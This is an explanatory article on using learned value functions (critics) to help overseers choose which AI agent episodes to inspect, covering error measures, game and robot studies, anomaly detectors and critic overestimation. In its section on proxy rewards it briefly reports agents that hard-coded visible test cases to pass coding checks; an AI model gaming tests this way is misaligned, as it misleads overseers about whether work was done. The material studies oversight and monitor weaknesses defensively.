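# How Far Overseers Can Trust Learned Value Functions

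## What is a learned value function, and how could an overseer use one?

A learned value function is a model that predicts how much reward an AI agent will go on to collect. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and is trained to repeat the actions that led to more reward. Engineers train value functions mainly to make this process less noisy. But a value function can make predictions throughout an agent's work, so overseers could also use it to choose which episodes to inspect closely, such as those where the predicted reward is low or suddenly falls. This helps only if those predictions reliably point to the episodes that need inspection.

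### Returns, values and a small example

An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to finish. At each step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. Its policy, $\pi$, is the part that picks the actions (some authors say "actor"). The return is the sum of rewards from some step onwards, usually with a discount on later ones:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

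The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine-tenths of the same reward now. A value function is the expected return under a given policy, either from a state or from a state after a particular action:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$$

The difference $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is the advantage: how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

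For any interesting task, nobody knows these expectations exactly, so a neural network estimates them. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) calls that network the critic and notes that researchers often call it "the value function" as well. The network's estimates can be wrong, so the critic can differ from the true value function.

Suppose a robot has three steps to carry a cup to a table. It earns a reward of 1 on delivery and nothing before, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

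| Step | What happens | Reward | Return from here | Critic's estimate of V | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot lifts the cup | 0 | 0.81 | 0.60 | +0.03 |
| 1 | It hurries, and its grip slips | 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.43 |
| 2 | It recovers and delivers the cup | 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | +0.70 |

The last column holds the temporal-difference (TD) error, which compares the critic's estimate with what the critic predicts one step later, once the reward for that step is in:

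$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

At step 1, the TD error is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.30 - 0.70 = -0.43$. After the last step, there is no further value to add. The three discounted TD errors sum to 0.21, which equals the return of 0.81 minus the first estimate of 0.60.

A TD error combines the effects of bad choices and bad luck, and an overseer who sees only V cannot separate them. Suppose that at step 1 the policy tightens its grip two times in three, with a Q of 0.80, and hurries one time in three, with a Q of 0.50. The average is the 0.70 in the table, so hurrying has an advantage of −0.20. The other −0.23 of the drop is luck, because hurrying does not usually end in a slip.

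### Two ways to train a critic

The simplest method is to wait until an episode ends, work out the return that followed each state, and fit the network to those numbers. For step 1 of the cup episode, the target is 0.90. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a critic this way for a robot that folds laundry and makes espresso. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company sorted observed returns into 201 bins and trained the network to predict the bin. The reward counts the steps to success, scaled so that the critic's output runs from −1 to 0, where 0 means the task is complete.

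The alternative is bootstrapping, which trains each estimate towards the target $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, which includes the critic's own estimate for the next state. For step 1 that target is 0.27, far from 0.90. Bootstrapping doesn't need a finished episode and is less affected by chance in any single episode, but an error in one estimate spreads to the estimates for earlier steps, which is one way overestimation arises.

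Many systems blend the two. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, set out the usual formula, in which a parameter $\lambda$ slides from pure bootstrapping at 0 to pure observed returns at 1:

$$R_t^{\lambda} = V(s_t) + \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the target for step 1 is about 0.59. Raising $\lambda$ generally lowers bias and raises variance. The choice of $\lambda$ matters to an overseer because it determines how much a critic is trained on actual outcomes and how much on its own forecasts.

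A learned value function estimates how well a particular policy will do. Amin and colleagues' critic starts out predicting how human demonstrators would do, and shifts towards a mixture of humans and robot as the robot's own episodes are added to the data. The policy also changes during training, so estimates from an earlier critic may not describe the current agent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the actor (the policy) and the critic as coupled learning systems, in which a poor critic misdirects the actor and an actor that changes too fast shifts the data the critic learns from.

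### What a critic is not

Critics are easily confused with reward models. A reward model scores what has already happened, whereas a critic predicts the rewards still to come. In language-model training, a reward model typically stands in for human preferences by scoring a finished response. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tabulates the types in use and notes that the boundaries are not always clear. For instance, an outcome reward model estimates at every token (one of the word fragments that language models read and write) the probability that the final answer will be correct. This resembles a critic, but developers train it on a fixed set of labelled answers, whereas a critic normally learns from the current policy's own attempts.

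The difference matters when a reward model scores an unfinished response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested how often ordinary reward models scored the preferred response in a pair higher. Across seven base models, the scores agreed with the preference labels 84% to 94% of the time on full responses, but only 48% to 60% of the time on the first half. Standard training uses only the score at the last token, so it does nothing to make the earlier scores meaningful. Adding two penalty terms, one for each of the training methods above, raised agreement on half responses to 88.9% for the largest model. Even then, the scores only approximated the expected final reward.

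"Critic" can also refer to a language model that writes a critique of some work. Lambert classifies models prompted to judge responses as "LLM-as-a-judge". These models give a verdict, often with an explanation, that need not be based on an expected return.

Robotics uses the term even more loosely. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 35 manipulation tasks, uses "value model" for any learned evaluator that scores how well a robot is carrying out an instruction. Many of these evaluators grade visible progress in video and do not predict the return of any particular policy. Results about them are useful evidence of how the readings below behave, but weaker evidence about critics in the strict sense.

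There may also be no critic for an overseer to read. Language-model developers used to routinely train one alongside the model, but many have since moved to methods that don't use a critic, such as GRPO. Venkatraman and colleagues explain that GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Overseers of a model trained this way would have to build a critic.

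### Four readings

In a hypothetical deployment, an agent completes 1,000 episodes a day, and reviewers have time to read about 150. Each episode ends with a reward of 1 if it passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails, with no discounting, so the value at any moment is the probability that the episode will pass. Of the 1,000 episodes, 60 are bad, meaning that a reviewer would want to act on them. For now, we assume that these are exactly the 60 that fail the check. Reviewers who choose 150 episodes at random will find about 9 of the bad ones. How many more could they find with a critic?

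Overseers might start with the level of the estimate. A low value predicts little further reward, which can mean either that the agent is in trouble or that little reward is left to win. Naderi and colleagues trained an agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft that pays 1 point for the first completion of each of 22 achievements. In the episode they plot, the estimate starts high, falls quickly as the agent collects achievements and then stays near zero for most of the rest. A reviewer who flagged low values would have flagged a successful agent. Values below zero were more informative. The agent ended 69.0% of its episodes by walking into lava, and the estimate was negative just before it did so in 71.84% of those cases. To interpret a level, an overseer therefore needs a baseline, such as the usual value at that stage of that task.

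A sudden drop is more specific, because it shows when something may have gone wrong. In Nikulkov's example, a language model asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers writes 10 where 8 belongs. The score falls sharply at that token and partly recovers as later numbers come out right. Amin and colleagues show similar drops when a robot makes visible mistakes. But some failures produce no drop. *Robometer* (2026) presents a reward model that tracks a robot's progress. Its score climbs and then plunges when the robot drops an object, but stays low throughout when the robot smoothly performs the wrong task.

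Drops are also less reliable than whole-episode scores. Liu and colleagues used the largest drop in each model's score to estimate when an error began. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, scored successful episodes above failed ones in 90.43% of pairs, but the estimated onset was off by an average of 29.72% of the episode's length. For the best model tested without demonstrations of the task, it was off by 25.46%. In one episode, a robot model's score dropped near the real error, but it had dropped further earlier, when nothing was wrong. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) suggests that training accounts for part of this. A model that learned from robots' retries and a critic of Amin and colleagues' type both had perfect scores at telling success from failure, but the model trained on retries was substantially better than the baselines at producing a local drop around subtle mistakes.

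Where a critic estimates Q, overseers can look at the spread across actions. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical when the best action's value exceeds the average over all actions by more than some threshold $\tau$:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > \tau$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions. Speeding up slightly hardly matters on an empty motorway, but it matters a great deal when the car in front brakes hard. A wide spread marks a moment when a mistake would be serious, whether or not the agent made one. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020) use the variance of Q across actions for the same purpose in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*. A narrow spread doesn't always mean the situation is safe. *Adaptive Failure Search Using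 Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) points out that when a collision is imminent, every action may have a similar value because nothing the agent does will help.

Huang and colleagues wanted people to look at critical states before trusting a robot, and they tested this with 72 participants using the video game Pong. Participants who saw the policy take a wrong action in a critical state trusted it less. Leaving a truly critical state out of the set did not significantly change the trust they reported. Reviewers may therefore notice a bad decision among the states the critic selects, but not notice when the critic has left one out.

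Finally, reviewers can sort whole episodes by a score and start from the top. This anomaly ranking needs a rule for turning each episode's value estimates into one number, such as the lowest value or the steepest drop. *TORL-VLA* (2026), on robots that work by touch, ranks short stretches of action by $-Q$, so the lowest values come first, and tests whether stretches near a human intervention rank higher than ordinary ones.

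In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) illustrate how useful a good ranking could be. They define the true criticality of a moment as the expected loss of return if random actions replace the agent's next $n$ choices, which they estimate by rerunning a simulator many times. They then use a proxy that needs much less computation, based on how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst, to estimate how many random actions the agent could take without losing more than a set amount. In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of the agent's losses, about nine times what chance would give. However, the game could be replayed at will, which is seldom possible for reviewers of 1,000 real episodes.

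Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) caution in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that not all anomalies are dangerous, and that too many false alarms wear out the people who answer them. They also argue that rewards are often unavailable once an agent is deployed. Much of a critic's appeal is that it can still make predictions then, but nobody may notice when those predictions are wrong, because nobody is scoring the outcomes.

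### Four ways to be wrong

A critic has an average bias if its estimates are too high or too low on average. If every estimate is 0.05 too high, the order of the 1,000 episodes stays the same and the reviewers read the same 150. The bias matters only if they use a fixed threshold, such as reading every episode scored below 0.5, because too few episodes will then fall below it.

A critic can be miscalibrated even when its predictions are right on average. Suppose it gives 0.99 to half the episodes and 0.89 to the other half, while the true pass rates are 0.96 and 0.92. The average prediction equals the average pass rate, 0.94, but the first prediction is 0.03 too high and the second is 0.03 too low. The riskier half still gets the lower value, so the ranking is again correct.

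A critic that discriminates poorly cannot rank episodes well. If it outputs 0.94 for every episode, it can be unbiased on average and perfectly calibrated, yet useless for choosing which to read. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), which studies models that predict the results of a robot's actions, calls a model failure-insensitive when its predictions do not separate successful action sequences from failed ones. The paper distinguishes this from optimism, since a model can give good and bad actions the same low value. *Mulligan* (2026), on robots that learn from practice and correction, warns that a critic can recognise successful episodes and still fail to pick out better actions, so the spread of Q may be worthless even when the critic ranks episodes well.

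The last kind of error occurs when a critic correctly predicts its reward, but that reward is an imperfect proxy for what people want. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) mentions that some programs its agents learned to write for MBPP, a set of short coding problems, hard-coded the test cases shown in the question. A critic that accurately predicts test results would rate such a program highly. If 20 of the 60 bad episodes pass the automatic check this way, a perfectly accurate critic puts those 20 at the bottom of the review list, so improving a critic's accuracy won't move them up.

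### Measures of error

Each common measure is sensitive to some of these errors and blind to others. For a yes-or-no outcome $y_i$ (1 or 0) and a predicted probability $p_i$, the Brier score is the mean squared error over $N$ episodes:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The score combines the effects of bias, miscalibration and poor discrimination, so it can mislead when failures are rare. If 94% of attempts succeed, a useless critic that always outputs 0.94 scores about 0.056, which looks excellent next to the 0.25 of a critic that always outputs 0.5.

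Expected calibration error isolates one part of this. Analysts sort predictions into $B$ bins, take the gap between the average prediction $\bar{p}_b$ and the average outcome $\bar{y}_b$ in each, and weight the gaps by the number of episodes $n_b$ in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

The miscalibrated critic above scores 0.03. The constant critic scores a perfect 0.

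When returns are not simply pass or fail, researchers often report explained variance, the share of the variation in returns $G$ that the critic's estimates $\hat V$ account for:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G - \hat V)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)}$$

An explained variance of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting a constant, and a bad enough critic scores below 0. A constant bias in the critic's predictions doesn't change the score. Explained variance can also be high when the agent is doing badly. In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning*, one version of the training algorithm PPO had explained variance above 0.95 late in each run, when the critic closely fit the returns of a policy whose reward had already collapsed.

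AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also AUROC) measures discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad episode gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so bias does not affect it, nor does any miscalibration that preserves the order. Measuring it requires episodes that the critic never trained on. *Mulligan* tracked a critic for a marker-insertion task through 25,000 further training updates. AUC fell from 0.943 to 0.897 on one held-out set of episodes and from 0.910 to 0.862 on another, while AUC on the training data rose to 1.000.

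Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures how closely two lists follow the same order, from −1 for exactly reversed to 1 for identical. It suits graded outcomes, but a high correlation can come from something irrelevant. Liu and colleagues correlated robot value models' scores with elapsed time in successful episodes, where progress and time rise together. One model, TOPReward-32B, reached 0.94. When they played the episodes forwards and then backwards, so that correct scores would rise and then fall, it reached only 0.25. Much of its earlier result came from a tendency to raise its scores over time, whether or not the robot was making progress.

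Precision among the top $k$ flagged is the share of the first $k$ episodes on the list that are bad, and it is the measure closest to the reviewers' own problem. With $k = 150$ and 60 bad episodes, it cannot exceed 40%, and random choice gives 6%. Two lists with the same AUC can differ in precision. If the scores of good and bad episodes follow two bell curves of equal width and the AUC is 0.90, about 44 of the 60 bad episodes are in the top 150, a precision of 29%. But a list that starts with 94 harmless episodes, followed by all 60 bad ones, also has an AUC of 0.90. Reviewers using that list would find 56 of the 60 bad episodes if they had time for 150 episodes, but none if they had time for only 90.

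## What have value functions revealed about agents in games and control tasks?

The best evidence for interpreting critics comes from games, where researchers can edit the world, replay an episode and compare the critic's predictions with what happens. In the games CoinRun and Crafter, critics have helped explain why agents failed and which features of a scene their networks respond to. On robots, value estimates can separate successes from failures better than chance, by a margin that varies widely between tasks.

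### Finding objects in a critic's predictions

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past saws and enemies to collect a coin at the end of the level. The only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, so the critic's estimate is effectively a discounted probability of finishing the level. In 2020, researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks trained an agent on about two billion steps of the game, then worked out which objects on the screen raised or lowered that estimate.

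Their method, attribution, divides a prediction among the things that contributed to it. The network first turns an image into a set of activations $a$ in a hidden layer, and the later layers, $F$, turn those activations into a value. The researchers scaled the activations up from zero to their actual level, tracked how sensitive the value was along the way, and added up the results:

$$\text{attribution} = a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

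Here $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The entries sum to $F(a) - F(0)$, the full difference between this prediction and the one the network would make with that layer set to zero. The researchers then grouped the entries into a few features and labelled each by looking at the images that activated it most. One feature responded to coins, another to saws, and another to enemies moving left. Overlaying the features on the game shows which parts of the screen raise or lower the predicted value.

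The agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually see why. In one case, a moving enemy briefly hid a saw. The agent had no memory, so it drifted in mid-air towards the saw, which reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. The researchers picked these cases by hand, so we can't infer from them how often the method would explain a failure.

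They also looked for mistakes in the critic by searching for moments when events turned out much better or worse than it had predicted. At one, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a saw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour, but a reviewer who flags sudden drops would have flagged the second one when nothing was wrong. Averaging over several steps would remove this false alarm but would also slow the response to real problems.

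To test their labels, the researchers edited the network's weights to erase one feature at a time, then ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels. Erasing the saw feature raised the share of levels lost to saws from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to other causes barely changed. Erasing the feature for left-moving enemies raised losses to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. It also raised losses to right-moving enemies from 0.12% to 0.97%, perhaps because enemies can turn round. Neither edit made the agent completely blind to the hazard in question. When the researchers made saws invisible, the original agent lost 32.20% of levels to them.

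This is strong evidence that the labels were right, but weaker evidence about the critic's accuracy, because the critic and the policy share the edited layer and the test measured only behaviour. The agent could lose to saws more often after the edit even if the critic's original estimate of 94% should have been 90%.

The labels also depended on varied training. An agent trained on only 100 fixed levels completed over 99% of those levels but fewer than 65% of new ones. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, but the features behind it detected irrelevant background objects. The network had probably memorised how long each level had left to run. A smooth, plausible value curve can therefore come from a critic that barely responds to hazards. Even the more varied levels always had the coin at the end, so training never separated the coin from the end of the level. Later tests with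 moved coins exposed this gap.

### What the Crafter critic responds to

Attribution starts from a prediction and looks for its causes. Naderi and colleagues worked in the other direction, changing one thing in a Crafter state and checking whether the estimate moved as the rules of the game imply it should. Their procedure, which they call expected ordering, has five steps:

1. Choose a set of states from recorded episodes.
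2. Make several edited copies of each state.
3. Use knowledge of the game to say which copies should have the higher values.
4. Count a success if the critic's estimates follow that order.
5. Report the share of states that succeed.

The agent can collect a diamond only if it is carrying an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took states from just before the agent collected its first diamond in an episode and made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. If the critic had learned only that diamonds go with reward, a diamond would raise its estimate even when the agent had no way to mine it. The critic passed only if it gave the highest value to the version with both.

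| Test | What has to hold | Cases | Passed | Random estimates would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Diamond with iron pickaxe beats the other three versions | 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron | Iron with stone pickaxe beats the other three versions | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| Plant | A ripe plant beats an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |
| Water | Visible water adds most value when health and water are both low | 9,473 | 82.3% | 23% |
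| Food | A visible cow adds most value when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.2% | 23% |
| Inventory | Late-game possessions lower the value of both an early and a late scene | 10,000 | 89.1% | 25% |

The plant result is the highest partly because that test is the easiest. The inventory result explains why the value curve in Crafter falls as the agent succeeds. This agent has no memory, so its critic has no record of the achievements already collected, but the agent's inventory is a good clue. Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories from two moments in each episode, one a fifth of the way through and the other four-fifths of the way through. In 89.1% of episodes, the later inventory lowered the value estimate in both scenes. The critic had learned to treat a large inventory as a sign that little reward was left to win.

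The critic's estimate was negative before most of the lava deaths, which helps to explain them. In addition to rewards for achievements, the agent loses 0.1 for each point of health it loses and gains 0.1 for each point it recovers. Recovery comes later, so discounting makes it worth less than the loss, and each cycle of injury and healing has a negative total. Walking into lava ends the episode without a penalty. In 99.2% of cases, the agent's food, water or energy was at 2 or below just before it walked into lava, so its health would soon start to fall.

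The rewards are enough to explain the negative estimates, though Naderi and colleagues call these states "depressed". When they trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava and got better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a plant. This is perhaps the best example of how a critic can help an overseer. The episode records alone would have shown that the agent kept dying in lava, but the negative values pointed to the reason, a flaw in the reward that the designers could fix.

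The negative values are less convincing as an alarm. They were missing from 28% of the lava deaths. Estimates also stay near zero for much of an episode, so a small error can change their sign, and a reviewer would need to know how often they turn negative when no lava follows. The negative values don't accurately forecast the lava deaths either. An agent that steps into lava receives no further rewards or penalties, so its return from that point is 0. A negative estimate makes sense only as an average that includes the chance of the agent staying alive and losing health.

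All the ordering test results in the table come from one agent trained with one random seed, and another training run might learn different shortcuts. The diamond, iron and plant tests use states from just before the agent succeeded, when the object was within reach. They don't test whether the critic values a distant diamond sensibly, or how it behaves in episodes that are going wrong, which are the ones an overseer most wants to understand.

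There is a further problem with stone, which the agent needs a wooden pickaxe to mine. The critic typically gives a state with stone and a pickaxe a lower value than the same state without the pickaxe, because the inventory shortcut outweighs the usefulness of the tool. The shortcut works in ordinary play, since an agent with no pickaxe usually has most of its achievements ahead of it. In the edited state, however, it makes the pickaxe lower the value when it should raise it. Stone is so common that the critic may well have learned the rule for mining it, but this test cannot detect that.

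### Finding the moments that matter

Overseers often need to know when to watch, even if they cannot say exactly what a critic responds to. The true criticality that Grushin and colleagues use for this, the expected cost of $n$ random actions from time $t$, can be written as:

$$c(t, n) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[G_t]$$

Here $\pi'(t,n)$ is the policy with the random actions inserted. Estimating it takes reruns that are too slow to do while an agent is working. The proxy is the gap between the agent's most and least favoured actions, and it needs only one pass through the network.

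Grushin and colleagues linked the proxy to true criticality by measuring both at 1,000 moments for each agent. For each level of the proxy, they found a value that true criticality stays below 95% of the time. The safety margin is the largest number of random actions for which this bound remains within a chosen tolerance. On held-out moments, the bounds held between 93% and 100% of the time, close to the intended 95%. One Beamrider agent could on average take 3.09 random actions before the expected loss might exceed 0.5. This margin was 0.53 one step before the agent was destroyed.

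The claim that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of losses comes from a further test on 100 Beamrider episodes. In 47% of them, the proxy just before the agent's destruction was among the highest 5% of all proxy values. But this agent's proxy was computed from its policy's action probabilities, so the result is not evidence about a value function. Grushin and colleagues also tested an agent whose proxy was the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values. For that agent the figure was 22%, still more than four times the 5% expected by chance. The two agents differ in other ways, so the choice of proxy may not explain the whole difference in results.

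"Could prevent" also holds only if the supervisor, with one step's warning, recognises a better action and takes it in time. Grushin and colleagues leave tests with human supervisors to future work. There would also be many false alarms, since 5% of a 2,000-step episode that ends in a single loss is 100 moments to watch.

Their definition fails when the agent itself is about to make a fatal move, because random actions would do no worse and true criticality is therefore low. The proxy can still be high, because the network has learned from similar situations that the choice of action matters. Grushin and colleagues found that margins did shrink before losses, which suggests that the proxy often works in these cases.

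### Detecting anomalies without rewards

Overseers of taxis or ships cannot return the world to an earlier state, and may have only a record of where each vehicle went. *OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) presents an anomaly detector for such records that learns from normal journeys alone and needs no rewards.

The detector starts with a network that learns to predict what a normal agent does next. The network gives every available action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues treat these scores as Q, and their average, weighted by the probabilities, as V. Further training pushes V to rise steadily over each normal journey. For any stretch of a new journey, the detector then computes two numbers:

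- **Action optimality** measures how far the Q-values of the chosen actions fall below those of the best actions.
- **Sequential association** is the Spearman correlation between V and time.

A standard outlier detector draws a boundary around the pairs of numbers that normal journeys produce, and flags any stretch that falls outside it.

Neither Q nor V is a value function in the strict sense. Adding 10 to every action's score in a state leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so learning to imitate normal agents cannot determine how valuable that state is. Requiring V to rise supplies the missing information by assumption. The assumption is reasonable for journeys to a destination in which every step carries the same penalty, but it would fail in Crafter, where the value falls as the agent succeeds.

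Wang and colleagues checked the value estimates in a simple taxi game by comparing them with values calculated from the rewards. The Spearman correlation was 0.997 for expert agents but 0.708 for agents that had taken six random actions, which is the kind of behaviour the detector is meant to catch.

The main tests used a simulated lunar lander, taxi journeys in Chengdu, and cargo ships and tankers in the Bass Strait. Recall is the share of anomalies the detector catches, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

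| Data | Share anomalous | Type of anomaly | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 5% | Much weaker agents | 99.6% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Lunar lander | 5% | Noise added to the states | 96.8% | 99.1% | 98.0% |
| Taxis | 14.3% | Detours | 77.2% | 84.0% | 80.4% |
| Taxis | 14.3% | Random actions | 79.3% | 81.6% | 80.4% |
| Ships | 9.1% | Detours | 28.7% | 63.9% | 39.6% |
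| Ships | 9.1% | Noise added to the states | 32.5% | 76.0% | 45.5% |

OIL-AD had a higher F1 than all seven methods Wang and colleagues compared it with. Both parts of the training helped. Average F1 was 74.0% with both, 57.6% with imitation alone, and 35.9% with only the requirement that V rise. But about seven in ten of its alarms on ships were false. Normal ships have many destinations and no roads to follow, so a legitimate route can easily look strange.

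The researchers created all the anomalies themselves, and most were crude. Detours replaced 60% of a journey, and the "random" taxis took a random action with 40% probability at each step. The weak landers had an average return of 57, against 281 for the normal ones. The results show that the two features can detect agents that are lost, clumsy or far off course. Both features would look normal for an agent that did something harmful while following a normal route.

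### Detecting failures in robots

Value-based monitoring has advanced fastest in robotics in 2025 and 2026. Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers such as Amin and colleagues already train critics for these models to detect failures as well as improve the policy.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this to work, which Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, set out. Suppose a detector predicts a probability of success $f$ partway through an episode. Let $Y$ be 1 if the robot eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $p$ be the true chance of success given everything so far. The expected Brier score is then

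$$\mathbb{E}[(f - Y)^2] = (f - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

The detector cannot change the second term, so the best it can do is predict $p$. With a reward of 1 for success and no discounting, $p$ is the policy's value. A good failure detector for these tasks is therefore a value function.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues improved SAFE, an existing detector that reads a robot model's internal activations, by retraining it with bootstrapping instead of on final outcomes. On simulated tasks the detector had not seen in training, this raised the AUC of one version of SAFE from 0.65 to 0.83 for the robot model π0. On a real Franka robot arm, the AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.68.

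Bootstrapped detectors had the best AUC on unseen tasks in four of six settings. On a real WidowX arm, however, an ordinary version of SAFE reached 0.83, while the best bootstrapped detector reached only 0.73. The comparison is fair for catching failures early. In the simulated tasks, successful episodes stop when the robot finishes and failed ones run until time expires, so a detector could score well from episode length alone. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prevented this by using predictions only up to the length of each task's shortest episode.

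The Franka result is modest in absolute terms. On unseen tasks, SAFE's Brier score was 0.288, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%, and the bootstrapped version's was 0.215. In the earlier example of 1,000 episodes a day, again assuming that scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.68 would mean finding about 20 of the 60 bad episodes, and an AUC of 0.83 would mean finding about 34.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also show how to set an alarm threshold using a method called conformal prediction. An overseer picks a rate, such as 5%, and the method uses past successes to set a threshold that no more than about 5% of new successful episodes should cross, provided the new episodes resemble the old ones. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the alarm will catch any particular share of failures.

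Other evidence from robots is more anecdotal. *Learning While Deploying* (2026), which studies a fleet of robots that keep learning as they work, plots value estimates for two attempts at making Gongfu tea. The estimate rises in the successful attempt and stays lower in the failed one after the robot stops making progress. The paper rightly describes the curves as qualitative diagnostics. Some critics also estimate something closer to progress than to the chance of success. In *To Err is Robotic* (2024), the critic that helps a robot proceed by trial and error was trained only on expert demonstrations, to estimate how much of the task was complete. Such training includes no failures from which a critic could learn to recognize a low chance of success.

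A model that tracks progress well can still be poor at detecting mistakes. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* compared several models on successful episodes, and Robometer's values tracked time most closely. But Robometer scored lowest, at 0.086, on a measure of whether a model's value is lower when the robot has to retry than it was before the mistake.

Recovery from mistakes is even harder to score. For the RoboValue benchmark, Liu and colleagues had operators steer robots into a mistake and then carry on, fix it, or try to fix it and fail. On failed repairs, a model passed only if its score fell at the mistake, rose during the attempt and fell again when the attempt failed. The best model, a version of Robo-Dopamine, passed 38.8% of the tests across the three kinds of episode. Guessing each rise and fall at random would give a pass rate of about 17%. Several models' scores rose during the repair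 attempt more reliably than they fell after it failed, so an overseer relying on them could think the robot was recovering when it still needed help.

The same model's scores barely depended on the instruction. It ranked successful episodes above failed ones in 86.4% of pairs. But when Liu and colleagues tested successful episodes against both the true instruction and versions with a changed object, action, placement or constraint, it scored the true instruction highest in only 1.2% of cases. Flora, the best model on this test, did so in 69.5%. An overseer who relied on a model with this weakness could miss a robot skilfully doing the wrong task.

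Some systems act on the critic's output directly. In *UniIntervene* (2026), a critic estimates the value of continuing, and a related measure of risk triggers an intervention when the robot has stagnated for some time. A critic isn't always the best basis for this. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that simulates 200 short futures and checks them for signs of failure, and compares it with ThriftyDAgger, which uses a critic trained to estimate the risk of failure. On four tasks, the overlap between alarms and human-labelled failures was between 0.21 and 0.32 for the new monitor and between 0.04 and 0.20 for ThriftyDAgger, where 1 is a perfect match. Neither monitor's alarms matched the labels closely, and the new monitor had an advantage because it learned from moments when people had stepped in.

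Even an accurate alarm may come too late, or the intervention may be worse than the failure it prevents. *RESCUE* (2026) tests robot monitors by branching from points along an episode to compare what happens if the robot continues, attempts a recovery, or stops and starts again. One simple monitor raised an alarm when the robot had gone too many steps without progress. With its threshold set at a nominal operating point of 5%, acting on its alarms added the equivalent of 0.08 resets per completed task, compared with never intervening. That monitor was not a critic, but a value-based alarm would also have to do better than never intervening.

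## Why do critics overestimate, and by how much?

Many critics predict more reward than their agents collect. The main cause is a training step that takes the highest of several noisy estimates, which is usually too high. Researchers have known about this since 1993 and have several ways to reduce it, but some make critics underestimate reward instead. An overseer therefore can't assume a value of 0.9 is accurate without knowing how developers trained the critic.

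### The highest of several noisy estimates

Q-learning, a standard way to train critics, tries to learn the value of acting as well as possible. Its training target for a state and action is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ ranges over the actions available there. Suppose $s'$ offers four actions, each truly worth 0, and the critic's estimates are +0.9, −0.3, +0.2 and −0.8. The errors average zero, but the maximum is 0.9, and that is the number that enters the target.

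To find the average size of this effect, let the four errors be independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with density $\varphi$ and cumulative distribution $\Phi$. The maximum is below $x$ only if all four errors are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^4$. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and its mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 4\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^3\,dx \approx 1.03$$

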